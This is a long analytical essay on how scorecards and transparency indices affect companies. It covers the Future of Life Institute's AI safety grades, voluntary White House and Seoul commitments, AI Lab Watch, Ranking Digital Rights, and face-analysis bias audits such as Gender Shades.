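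Describing a test also restricts a company less than promising to pause. The description takes staff time and may help a competitor a little, but it leaves the company free to act as it likes. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the danger is remote, but could become very hard to keep once a model approaches the threshold. As models become more capable, companies might therefore publish more about their tests while weakening their promises. Scoring companies on whether they keep their promises could encourage this, since a vague promise is harder to break, although there is no direct evidence that the grades had this effect.

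The companies' public statements fit this explanation. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three positions depend on other leading developers stopping at the same time under terms everyone can check. A company can reasonably argue that stopping alone would just give the lead to a less careful competitor. But if every company makes its promise conditional on the others, none has to stop first, and reviewers warned that this encourages a race to the bottom.

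The institute's summary says that reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the detailed findings attribute this judgement to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. Anyone can confirm the changes themselves by comparing the old and new versions of a published framework. Disclosure helped here, because outsiders could not have detected the retreat if companies had kept their original pledges private. The institute has asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the changes.

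### Advocacy and subjective grading

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stricter rules on AI. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed this statement. A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's policy, however much it discloses.

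Kulp reports that Tegmark wants a regulator for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration, so that companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. When the Future of Life Institute published its July 2025 grades, Tegmark said they showed that "self-regulation simply isn't working". The index is meant to get companies to improve voluntarily, but poor grades help the institute argue for regulation, and large improvements would weaken that argument. This is a reason to examine the evidence behind the grades, though it doesn't show that they are unfair.

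The reviewers are not employees of the institute, but many share its concerns. Axios notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are worried about advanced AI. Four people have graded every edition: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. Revanur runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Russell has called publicly for much stronger safeguards. A panel with more varied views might have graded the companies differently, especially on existential safety, where experts disagree about how serious the danger is.

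The institute replies to such concerns in its account of its methods, saying that it chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, gives them fixed grading scales and publishes the evidence they use. It also concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting experts weigh the indicators makes their grades less consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, but this means outsiders can't tell whether a C came from reviewers who all gave a C or from some who gave a B and others a D. Stanford's researchers, by contrast, reported how often their scorers agreed and published a justification for every point.

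Mistral objected to its failing grade on different grounds, telling Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight models, which let businesses build in the safety controls they need and let outsiders examine them. This is partly true. Reviewers criticised Meta in 2024 for releasing its models' weights, because malicious users can remove the safeguards, and the institute later advised the company to be more cautious about releasing them. Stanford's index, by contrast, awards a point for releasing weights.

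The objection doesn't explain all of Mistral's low grade. Reviewers also marked it down for poor results on safety tests and for having no safety framework. Meta had published one while releasing open-weight models.

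## Scoring companies on whether they keep their promises

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers decide for themselves what good practice is, so a company can dismiss a low grade as a difference of opinion. It is harder to dismiss a narrower kind of scorecard, in which researchers look for public evidence that companies kept their promises to governments. Researchers have scored companies this way on commitments made to the White House from 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

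### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Two of the four researchers had worked on Stanford's index, and the team used a similar method. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and two scorers looked for evidence published by 31 December 2024. They counted only what a company had disclosed about itself, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

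Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
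| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Helping to solve society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Companies received some of these points by default. Eight companies each received all four points for labelling because they had no models that generate audio or images. Palantir received three points for protecting model weights because the researchers did not consider it a developer of advanced models. Without these 35 points, the overall average would be about 50%.

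The commitments were also vague, which made them hard to score. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, which left about seven disagreements per company. The agreement rate for Stanford's 2025 index was 89%. Companies had promised to protect children, for example, without saying how. Meta earned the point for this commitment by working with child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no points for them, because it did not show that they covered the risks named in the commitment.

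A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because seven of the eight commitments could be kept in private. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so it is the fairest test. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety tests that met the researchers' standard. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published some safety results but didn't earn the point because none of those results covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

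A point doesn't prove the promise changed anything either. The researchers scored each company only once, and their automated search covered activity from the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. Meta earned two points, for a climate partnership and a free AI course, with sources dated 2022. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

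The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Members earned points for belonging to the forum on two indicators about sharing information, but two points out of 30 account for at most seven percentage points of the gap. The July 2023 signatories also outscored the September group, 69% to 45%. Signing early probably wasn't the reason, because six of those seven companies belong to the forum and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%.

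A company can do well on one scorecard and badly on another. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but scored 35 out of 100 in Stanford's 2025 index, while IBM scored 53% on the commitments and 95 in the index. The commitments emphasise testing, security and cooperation, which the largest developers have the most reason to invest in. Stanford's index gives a third of its points for information about how a company built its model, which those developers tend to withhold.

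### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run the model without paying to develop it. The companies promised the White House that they would keep unreleased weights in a secure environment, give access only to staff who need it and set up a programme to detect insider threats.

Wang and colleagues found the least evidence for this commitment. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points, and Amazon and Google earned one each. The abstract lists the other 11 companies as scoring zero and gives an average of 17%. The results section gives 23% because it includes three points that Palantir received by default, although the researchers found no evidence from the company.

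Some companies scored zero even though they had said something relevant. Inflection said it restricted access to its data and code but did not mention weights. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. IBM sold security services of this kind to customers but did not clearly say that it used them for its own models.

In Stanford's 2025 index, eight of 13 companies earned the point for describing how they prevent theft of their model weights. Wan and colleagues contrast this with the 11 companies that had published nothing, and say their own process led some companies to disclose new information.

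The share of companies disclosing something was about twice as high in Stanford's index (eight of 13) as in Wang and colleagues' study (five of 16), but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only six of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments were in Stanford's index. The standard also changed, from three specific practices to one general question about security measures. Seven companies wrote their own reports for Stanford, whereas Wang and colleagues had to find all their information themselves.

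Comparing the same companies gives a much smaller change. Wan and colleagues' paper doesn't name the eight companies, but its scores for related indicators imply that they were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. The table shows the six companies that both studies scored.

| Company | White House points, end of 2024 (out of 3) | Stanford point, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
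| Anthropic | 2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2 | Yes |
| Amazon | 1 | Yes |
| Google | 1 | Yes |
| IBM | 0 | Yes |
| Meta | 0 | No |

Four of the six had already published something by the end of 2024, and five had by 2025. Only IBM went from no credit to some. The other nine companies with no evidence in the first study have no later score, so it is unclear whether they have disclosed anything since.

IBM's case fits Wan and colleagues' claim, because IBM wrote its own report in answer to their questions. AI21 Labs and Writer also wrote their own reports and may be further examples, but neither had signed the White House commitments, so they have no earlier scores to compare. Mistral is a less likely example, because the researchers compiled its report from public sources. Amazon, Google and OpenAI may have added detail to what they had already published.

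The index therefore probably prompted a few disclosures on this subject, but far fewer than the two headline figures suggest. IBM may not have changed its security. It already sold such protections to others, so it may only have had to say that it used them itself. Its flagship model also has open weights, which need protection from theft only until IBM releases them.

Many companies are reluctant to describe their security in case it helps an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could help attackers, but note that at least one company had met each of the three indicators. It is therefore hard to justify hiding whether any protection exists, even if the details should stay private.

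### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check because they specified a document and a deadline. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Companies had to publish their thresholds before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

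Sixteen companies initially signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four joined later. The government was still adding names on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute found frameworks at only three of the six companies it graded, all of which had signed in Seoul. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published the fullest count since the deadline. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published frameworks.

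METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, covers the other eight signatories. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, without a framework for severe risks, although it came top of Stanford's transparency index.

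The promise alone doesn't explain why 12 companies published frameworks. METR notes that the first frameworks appeared in September 2023, eight months before the summit, so some companies published one without first promising governments they would. For the rest, the nearest thing to a comparison group is the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026. Seven had signed in Seoul, and five of those had a framework. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed and had no framework.

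Signing the promise may not explain this pattern, because the companies' home countries fit it slightly better. None of the three Chinese companies had a framework, including Zhipu AI, which had signed. Five of the other six did, and the exception was Mistral, which had also signed. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of signing from the effect of where a company is based.

The deadline seems to have affected when companies published. Meta had nine months to prepare its framework, and a Stein-Perlman post linked to it on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit. Other companies released theirs around the same time. A company that had planned to publish anyway would have had no particular reason to choose that week. But xAI still had only a draft in July 2025.

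Any effect of the trackers is harder to find. Companies may have published on time because they expected someone to check, but METR's list does not rank them, and METR states that including a document is not an endorsement. Naming the companies that missed the deadline has also had little visible effect, since Mistral and Zhipu AI still had no framework in mid-2026.

The most plausible explanation is that the promise gave companies a specific task and the deadline determined when they did it, while the trackers mainly showed outsiders which companies had not done it. New laws in California and Europe also gave companies a reason to publish or expand their frameworks later in 2025, so the trackers had even less influence on documents from that period.

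Counting documents also doesn't show whether companies would keep the more important promise, which is to hold back a dangerous model. A company that publishes a framework stays on the list even if it later weakens its pledge to pause development, as four companies have done. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know the company's test results and what its managers decided, and companies don't have to publish either in full.

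### What became of AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch was a scorecard run by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who is worried that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe. In his 2024 launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he said he had listed actions companies could take to improve safety and evaluated companies against the list. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he called the new version up to date and better than the old one, and said he was happy with its structure.

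Stein-Perlman's standard for protecting model weights was much stricter than the White House commitments or Stanford's index. He scored seven companies on whether they were preparing to defend their weights and code against the most capable attackers in the world by the time AI greatly speeds up research. The highest score was 5%, and five companies got zero. He headlined a June 2025 issue of his newsletter "AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights". A company could therefore earn Stanford's point for describing its security and still, in his view, be almost entirely unprepared for the most capable attackers.

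In September 2025 he stopped maintaining the site. In a notice on the home page, he says he may return or hand it over to someone else, but he doesn't give a reason for stopping or say whether the scorecard had influenced any company.

In one of his last newsletters, excerpted in Reletter's directory entry *AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful". He reported that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreement. This shows only that one company did not respond publicly to one criticism. Staff at xAI or elsewhere may have read the scorecard and used it in internal arguments, as Stanford's researchers hope employees will do with their index, but Stein-Perlman did not claim this in the notice or in that issue.

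## Ranking Digital Rights: an earlier index of technology companies

People who score AI companies hope that employees will use the scores to argue for more openness, but most of the evidence of this comes from the scorers. An older index offers some evidence from inside companies. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a non-profit initiative, has scored internet and telecoms companies since 2015 on policies that affect their users' privacy and freedom of expression. In 2018 an outside researcher asked some of those companies what they had done with their scores.

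### How the index works

Rebecca MacKinnon, who wrote a book about corporate and government power over the internet, founded Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) in 2013, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ran the index from 2024 to 2026. The index grew from 16 companies in 2015 to 24 in 2019, as the World Economic Forum's *Ranking Digital Rights* notes. In *Theory and Strategy*, an early statement of its aims, RDR said it wanted to give human rights advocates and investors a tool for pressing companies to change.

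In the 2018 edition, RDR scored 22 companies on 35 indicators. Some cover governance, such as whether the board oversees human rights issues and whether the company trains its staff in them. Others cover freedom of expression, such as whether a company tells users when and why it removes their posts. The rest cover privacy, including what data a company collects and how it uses them. RDR divides most indicators into smaller questions, so a company can earn partial credit for an incomplete answer, which Stanford's yes-or-no scoring does not allow.

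The two designs are otherwise similar. Both teams judge documents against fixed criteria, show companies their provisional results and publish the detailed scores. RDR counts only policies that companies have published by a cut-off date, as Stanford's researchers did in 2023. A company therefore can't raise its score by giving RDR private information, and a switch to company-prepared reports can't explain a higher score.

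RDR also gives credit for what a policy promises, such as a commitment to resist improper government demands, so its scores measure more than disclosure. But it does not judge which posts a company should remove. A platform with harmful rules can still earn points by explaining them clearly, just as a developer can earn a point on Stanford's index by disclosing that it pays very low wages.

### What companies said about their scores

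Lauren Kogen, a communication researcher, first evaluated RDR for the US State Department, which helped fund RDR, and published a study based on that work in 2022. Kogen read RDR's internal documents and interviewed 12 company representatives, 11 of them from ranked companies, and representatives of 14 civil society groups. Bommasani and colleagues cite the study as a unique demonstration of an index's impact.

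Fifteen of the 22 ranked companies had discussed their preliminary results with RDR. Kogen found that most ranked companies tried to get good scores and were disappointed when they didn't. Eight of the 12 company interviewees said explicitly that they had changed their disclosures to match the index's recommendations.

Kogen's interviewees said they had revised their companies' published statements because of an index. Their accounts support two steps in Stanford's theory of change: companies care how they compare with their peers, and they use the indicators as a list of things to publish. The AI cases offer no evidence this direct. The wording of IBM's answers suggests that its staff used Stanford's sample answers as a guide, but IBM attributes its openness to other causes.

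It is less clear who inside the companies made this happen, because the study is mainly about civil society groups and Kogen only briefly summarises the company interviews. The summary does not show whether lawyers, human rights staff or executives pushed for it, or whether anyone resisted.

*On the Difficulties of Incentivizing Online Privacy through Transparency* (2018) reports how German health insurers reacted after researchers scanned their websites and ranked them on privacy. Almost all the insurers that responded, 12 in total, forwarded the report to their IT departments. One respondent was surprised to learn of alternatives to its privacy-invasive technology. This fits the idea that an outside score can correct an oversight if it reaches someone who can act on it.

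Nine other insurers complained, most of them poorly ranked, and eight of the nine asked the researchers to exclude them from future scans. Three said they were investigating whether the scan was an illegal attack on their systems. Concern about reputation can therefore lead a company to challenge the scorer as well as to fix the problem. The researchers could scan public websites without the owners' help, but a company can more easily avoid an index that relies on company-prepared reports, by declining to prepare one.

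### Advocates made little use of the data

RDR expected advocates to put pressure on companies, and some did. Five of the civil society groups Kogen interviewed were using the data as evidence of corporate failings or thought they probably would. One said the index had made its advice to companies, "or our threat", more credible. Another interviewee wanted a well-researched source to cite when lobbying.

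But seven of the 14 groups had used the index only superficially, even though they considered it highly relevant. Each edition produced more than 10,000 data points, and Kogen concludes that many groups found them overwhelming. They wanted RDR to pick out the most striking results and write the stories for them. RDR is small and takes a year to do the scoring, so it couldn't produce a separate account for every group. Kogen suggests teaching advocates to look up the few indicators that matter to them.

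The companies changed their disclosures even though half of the advocates in the sample had barely used the scores. In the Transparency Policy Project's "action cycle", users have to react to the information before companies respond, but here the prospect of looking worse than competitors may have been enough. However, Kogen did not interview investors or journalists, and a few active groups could have been enough to worry a company.

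Access Now, a digital rights group, has used the index more systematically. It writes to ranked companies and asks each for one improvement based on the company's results. By March 2020, ten of 24 companies had replied publicly. Access Now reported that eleven had replied to the next round by July 2021. In 2022 the group wrote to 14 companies and was still waiting for replies from nine, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now calls on 14 big tech companies*. A public reply is also a weak result, since a company can reply without changing anything.

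In 2017 Ranking Digital Rights gave Apple 17% for governance, the lowest score of any American company, and noted that Apple had made no commitment to respect users' freedom of expression. Apple made such a commitment in February 2020, and Access Now described this as a response to pressure from civil society. By 2022 Ranking Digital Rights had raised Apple's governance score to 50%. This sequence of events doesn't show how much the ranking added to the pressure on Apple.

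### How much the interviews can show

Interviewees from at least seven of the 22 ranked companies, about a third, reported changing their disclosures. The true share could be much higher, because Kogen interviewed people at only half of the companies. DW Akademie noted when the 2018 results came out that most of the 22 had improved their scores since 2017, but a higher score doesn't show why a company changed its policies.

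Companies that agreed to an interview were probably more interested in the index than those that didn't, and they may have wanted to sound cooperative to RDR's evaluator. A company that rewrote one sentence also counts the same as one that overhauled its privacy policy. The interviews are therefore good evidence that companies sometimes use an index in this way, but poor evidence of how often they do or how much they change.

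Employees' accounts also can't show what companies would have published without the index. In 2017 three European telecoms companies, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone, joined the Global Network Initiative, a body that helps companies respond to government censorship and surveillance. In the *Executive summary* of its 2018 index, Ranking Digital Rights reported that all three had since improved their governance disclosures. An employee at one of them could truthfully credit the index with a change that membership would soon have required anyway.

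Given these limits, Kogen concludes that the index had "at least a limited impact" on disclosures, but that the extent was unclear. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the study more strongly, saying that the index had "clear influence". They also say that the 2018 index ranked 26 companies, which is the number in a later edition.

### Scores from 2017 to 2026

The table shows three companies' scores across six editions, taken from RDR's report cards *Microsoft Corp*, *Microsoft Corp* (2025), *Telefónica, S.A.* and *Vodafone Group Plc*. The latest scores are from 2025 for Microsoft and 2026 for Telefónica and Vodafone.

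| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 62% | 61% | 62% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Telefónica | 33% | 41% | 57% | 49% | 57% | 57% |
| Vodafone | 48% | 52% | 52% | 42% | 41% | 39% |

Telefónica's, Vodafone's and Microsoft's scores each fell by eight to 12 points in 2020, when RDR added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms. Most other companies' scores fell too. RDR warns readers about this directly beneath the chart on each report card, the place where Stanford's 2025 results most needed a similar warning. The scores for 2017 and 2018 are easier to compare because, as Gutermuth notes in *Unsere vernetzte Welt verstehen*, both editions used the same 35 indicators. From 2017 to 2018, Telefónica gained eight points, Vodafone gained four and Microsoft lost one.

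Telefónica's rise is the most impressive, and it has mostly lasted. The company also acted on RDR's 2022 recommendation to strengthen its security practices. By the next edition, it had disclosed that it monitors employees' access to user data and had promised not to take legal action against people who report security flaws. But Telefónica left the Global Network Initiative in 2022 and later said less about how it assesses its effects on human rights. RDR calls this the company's first real decline. Telefónica's score stayed at 57% only because RDR had re-evaluated some earlier answers, so a company's disclosure can change even when its score does not.

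Microsoft's score stayed at 50%, although it disclosed more in some areas and less in others. By 2022 it had partly followed RDR's advice to publish more data on the content it removes, and its search engine, Bing, disclosed more about moderating advertisements than any other service in the ranking. By 2025 Microsoft had stopped publishing the number of advertisements it restricted on Bing, but it had begun to explain how it would notify people affected by a data breach.

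Vodafone did not maintain its policy on data breaches, even though for four editions of the index it was the only company with a comprehensive one. By 2026 the policy was out of date and had lost important details.

### What happened during the long gap

RDR published no full ranking of internet platforms between 2022 and 2025, and none of telecoms companies between 2022 and 2026. Disclosure mostly didn't fall during these gaps, which suggests that companies weren't disclosing only because they expected a new score every year or two.

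*Score changes since 2022* (2025) compares 13 platforms on the same questions in both editions, correcting for small changes in how Ranking Digital Rights had applied its criteria. Ten improved, though several gained only about a point, including Amazon (1.17) and Meta (0.9). Alibaba gained the most, and Baidu gained 4.43 points.

RDR attributes the Chinese companies' progress to their government's three-year crackdown on the technology industry and to pressure from international investors, and doesn't claim credit for it. This explanation is plausible, since the gains were largest in governance, where the companies described new oversight arrangements. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent still disclosed nothing about government demands for censorship or user data (Ranking Digital Rights, *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts*, 2025).

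X, formerly Twitter, lost 14.62 points, the largest fall in the index's history. Ranking Digital Rights' *2022 Big Tech Scorecard* (2022) had ranked Twitter first, under a headline warning that Elon Musk's purchase of the company might threaten progress. Musk took the company private and dissolved its board. By 2025 it ranked seventh, with 40% overall and 9% for governance.

X also published no transparency reports for two years. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) reports that the share of government censorship and surveillance demands that X fully complied with rose from 50% to 80% in the six months after the purchase. Users therefore lost regular information about these demands just as X became more willing to comply. X published a new report in September 2024, a month after RDR's cut-off date, so its score would probably have been somewhat higher with a later cut-off.

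Twitter's top rank did not protect its disclosures from a change of owner. This is a particular concern if an index works through sympathetic employees, because new management can dismiss or overrule them. AI developers' disclosures could be just as easy to reverse where no law requires them.

Telecoms companies' average score rose from 29 to 34 between 2022 and 2026. In its 2026 *Executive Summary*, Ranking Digital Rights reports that nine of the 12 companies improved, most of them in the lower half of the ranking, while the top three from 2022 (Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T) all declined. Regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern, but it doesn't explain why MTN and América Móvil rose from sixth and seventh to second and third. Ranking Digital Rights also found substantial changes in both companies' policies.

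European law may have contributed to these improvements. RDR notes that the biggest ones were in board oversight and risk management, which the EU's sustainability reporting directive emphasises. It adds that multinationals outside the EU also use the directive as a benchmark. Without a comparison group of similar companies that RDR did not score, the effect of the law cannot be separated from that of the index.

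### Better policies, with less improvement for users

The telecoms companies progressed mostly in what they wrote about governance. All 12 said for the first time that they assess human rights risks in some form, and four published AI principles for the first time. Only Telefónica and Telenor described in detail how they monitor their use of AI. None of the 12 released figures on content or accounts they had restricted for breaking company rules.

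Ranking Digital Rights (2026) found the companies less transparent than four years earlier about network shutdowns and government demands for censorship, which are among the subjects that matter most to users. A company can easily publish a statement of principles, but figures on how often it obeys a government could embarrass both the company and the government.

Some of the changes were useful to users. Four telecoms companies, including Orange and Vodafone, explained for the first time how customers could opt out of targeted advertising. Alibaba and Baidu gave users new ways to obtain copies of their personal data. It is hard to tell from a published policy whether an option is new or only newly described, but describing an existing option still helps customers who didn't know about it.

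Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has become less hopeful about the largest companies. In *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, it announced in 2026 that it was becoming independent and would also work with smaller platforms and community projects. It said it would still talk to the companies it ranks, but would not help them with "transparency washing". After 13 years of work, it expects that on some fronts big technology companies "won't narrow the most critical gaps any time soon".

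## Face recognition audits: named companies compared with unnamed ones

Two studies of face analysis software give better evidence than the interviews about Ranking Digital Rights of what companies would have done without public scoring. Researchers tested software from three companies, named the companies publicly, and later retested them alongside two companies they had not named. Stanford's team borrowed this design in 2024 when it compared returning companies with newcomers.

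### The first audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. All three sold tools that other businesses could build into their own products. The audit covered only gender classification, which labels a face as male or female. Face recognition is a different task, which matches a face to a particular person.

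Existing test sets consisted mostly of people with lighter skin (80% in one and 86% in another), so software could score well on them while making many errors on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

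The three products had overall error rates of 6% to 12% in April and May 2017. All three had error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men. The rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Megvii and 34.7% at IBM. Guessing would be wrong half the time on this task.

Photo quality might have explained some of this, because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

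### Notice before publication

Buolamwini gave notice much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw, who tell the company privately and give it time to respond before they publish. She sent the results to the three companies in the week before Christmas 2017, without telling any of them which others she had tested. *The New York Times* reported the findings and named the companies about seven weeks later.

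IBM replied immediately and released a new version about two months after the notice. Buolamwini presented IBM's figures for that version alongside her own. Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Megvii had not replied by 6 February 2018, according to *Gender Shades*, MIT Media Lab's Q&A about the project.

Microsoft released its improved version in late June. It said it had expanded its training data, collected new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It claimed to have cut errors for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Megvii updated Face++ a day later, but Fortune (2018) reported that the company had not said publicly whether it meant to respond to the study.

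### The second audit

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions of the named companies' products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) compares the results with those for Amazon and for Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which the first audit had named. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

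| Company | Named in first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% | – | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% | – | 8.7% |

The test set contains about 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's software got roughly 56 of them wrong in 2017 and four in 2018. Amazon's got about 85 wrong in 2018. None of the five products did better on darker-skinned women than on any other group, even after the updates.

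Amazon responded very differently from the three companies in the first audit. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed AI at AWS, called the study misleading. He wrote that the researchers had tested an outdated version, had not stated what confidence threshold they had used, and had drawn conclusions about face recognition from tests of gender classification. Amazon's own test of more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

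The complaint about the version is partly fair. Amazon had improved the product in November 2018, before the study came out in January, but the researchers had tested the version on sale in August. The complaint about confidence matters less than it seems. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured, because IBM counted only the faces its software classified with at least 99% confidence. Leaving out uncertain cases removes many of the mistakes, and Buolamwini and Gebru had already found that IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women.

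A group of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, publicly defended the study, arguing that bias in one kind of face software is a reason to worry about the other (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*).

### How far naming explains the difference

These results are much better evidence than a rising average in an index. The companies, photographs and scoring stayed the same, so neither a composition effect nor a change of criteria can explain the improvement. Outsiders measured the systems through the interface customers use, so no company could improve its results by filling in a form more carefully.

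The unnamed companies also help to rule out a general improvement in the technology as the explanation. The study's most obvious gap is that Raji and Buolamwini have no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, but these two companies almost certainly improved less than the named ones over those 15 months. The named companies' error rate for darker-skinned women fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. To have improved as much, Kairos would have had to start at 45% and Amazon at 54%, which is worse than guessing.

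The comparison covered only five companies, so it doesn't show that naming made the difference. If naming had no effect and the researchers had picked three of the five at random, the named companies would still have been the best three one time in ten.

The researchers also did not choose the comparison companies at random. They added Amazon after learning that it was promoting its product to police forces, and Kairos because its founder had spoken publicly about the first audit. Amazon was therefore already under pressure, and Kairos knew about the problem. This makes their poor results more striking, because knowing about the audit was evidently not enough to produce good ones. But Kairos was also far smaller than IBM or Microsoft, and may have needed more time or data.

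IBM's case is the weakest of the three. Ruchir Puri, an IBM executive, said the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper", according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. By that account, IBM began the work around the time of the first test, months before it received the results. IBM might have been playing down an embarrassment, but it released the new model so soon after the notice that it had probably begun work beforehand. IBM also misclassified only about 15 fewer women than Kairos in 2018.

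Without IBM, the case for naming depends on two companies. The evidence is clearer for Microsoft, which presented its update as a response to recent concerns about skin tone and gender, and linked to the audit. Microsoft also had an advantage the others lacked, because Gebru had joined its research division by the time the paper came out. Megvii improved the most but explained the least, though Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources, so it may have explained itself in Chinese. Megvii released its update one day after Microsoft's, which was too soon to have retrained a classifier in response.

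Amazon's November update complicates the comparison further. O'Brien reports that Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that summer, so Amazon may have been reacting to her work before she named it. It may also have been making the same fixes as its competitors a few months later, in which case naming affected when companies fixed the problem more than whether they fixed it.

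Companies could also have tuned their software to the test. The researchers did not give them the photographs, but the 2018 paper explained where the photographs came from, and IBM built its own version of the set. Software tuned to official portraits of politicians might do worse on other people, or in bad light. Only a test on a new set of faces could settle this, and Raji and Buolamwini recommended using one.

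Being named in the audit probably led Microsoft, and perhaps Megvii, to improve sooner, while IBM's improvement was already under way. This is still stronger evidence of an effect than exists for any of the AI indices.

### Whether the gains spread

Gender classification improved, but other face software still made more errors on some groups than on others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry, that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, and the rates tended to be highest for African American women.

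The best products did much better. The technology think tank ITIF (2019) pointed out that the leading algorithm in an earlier round of NIST's tests made fewer errors on black women than on white men. It argued that critics were relying on results from older versions of products that were improving anyway. But one excellent algorithm is weak evidence about the rest of the market, and the unnamed companies' 2018 results suggest that general progress could be slow.

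Later reviews of the research are mostly pessimistic. *Two-Face* (2021), another audit of commercial systems, cites follow-up studies that found that disparities persisted after the first audit and that results varied with the date of the test. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes continuing disparities in face recognition and in software that estimates age or emotion. Neither paper reports how much the three named companies improved on tasks outside the audit, which would be the best test of whether they had fixed the cause of the disparities or only improved on the audited task.

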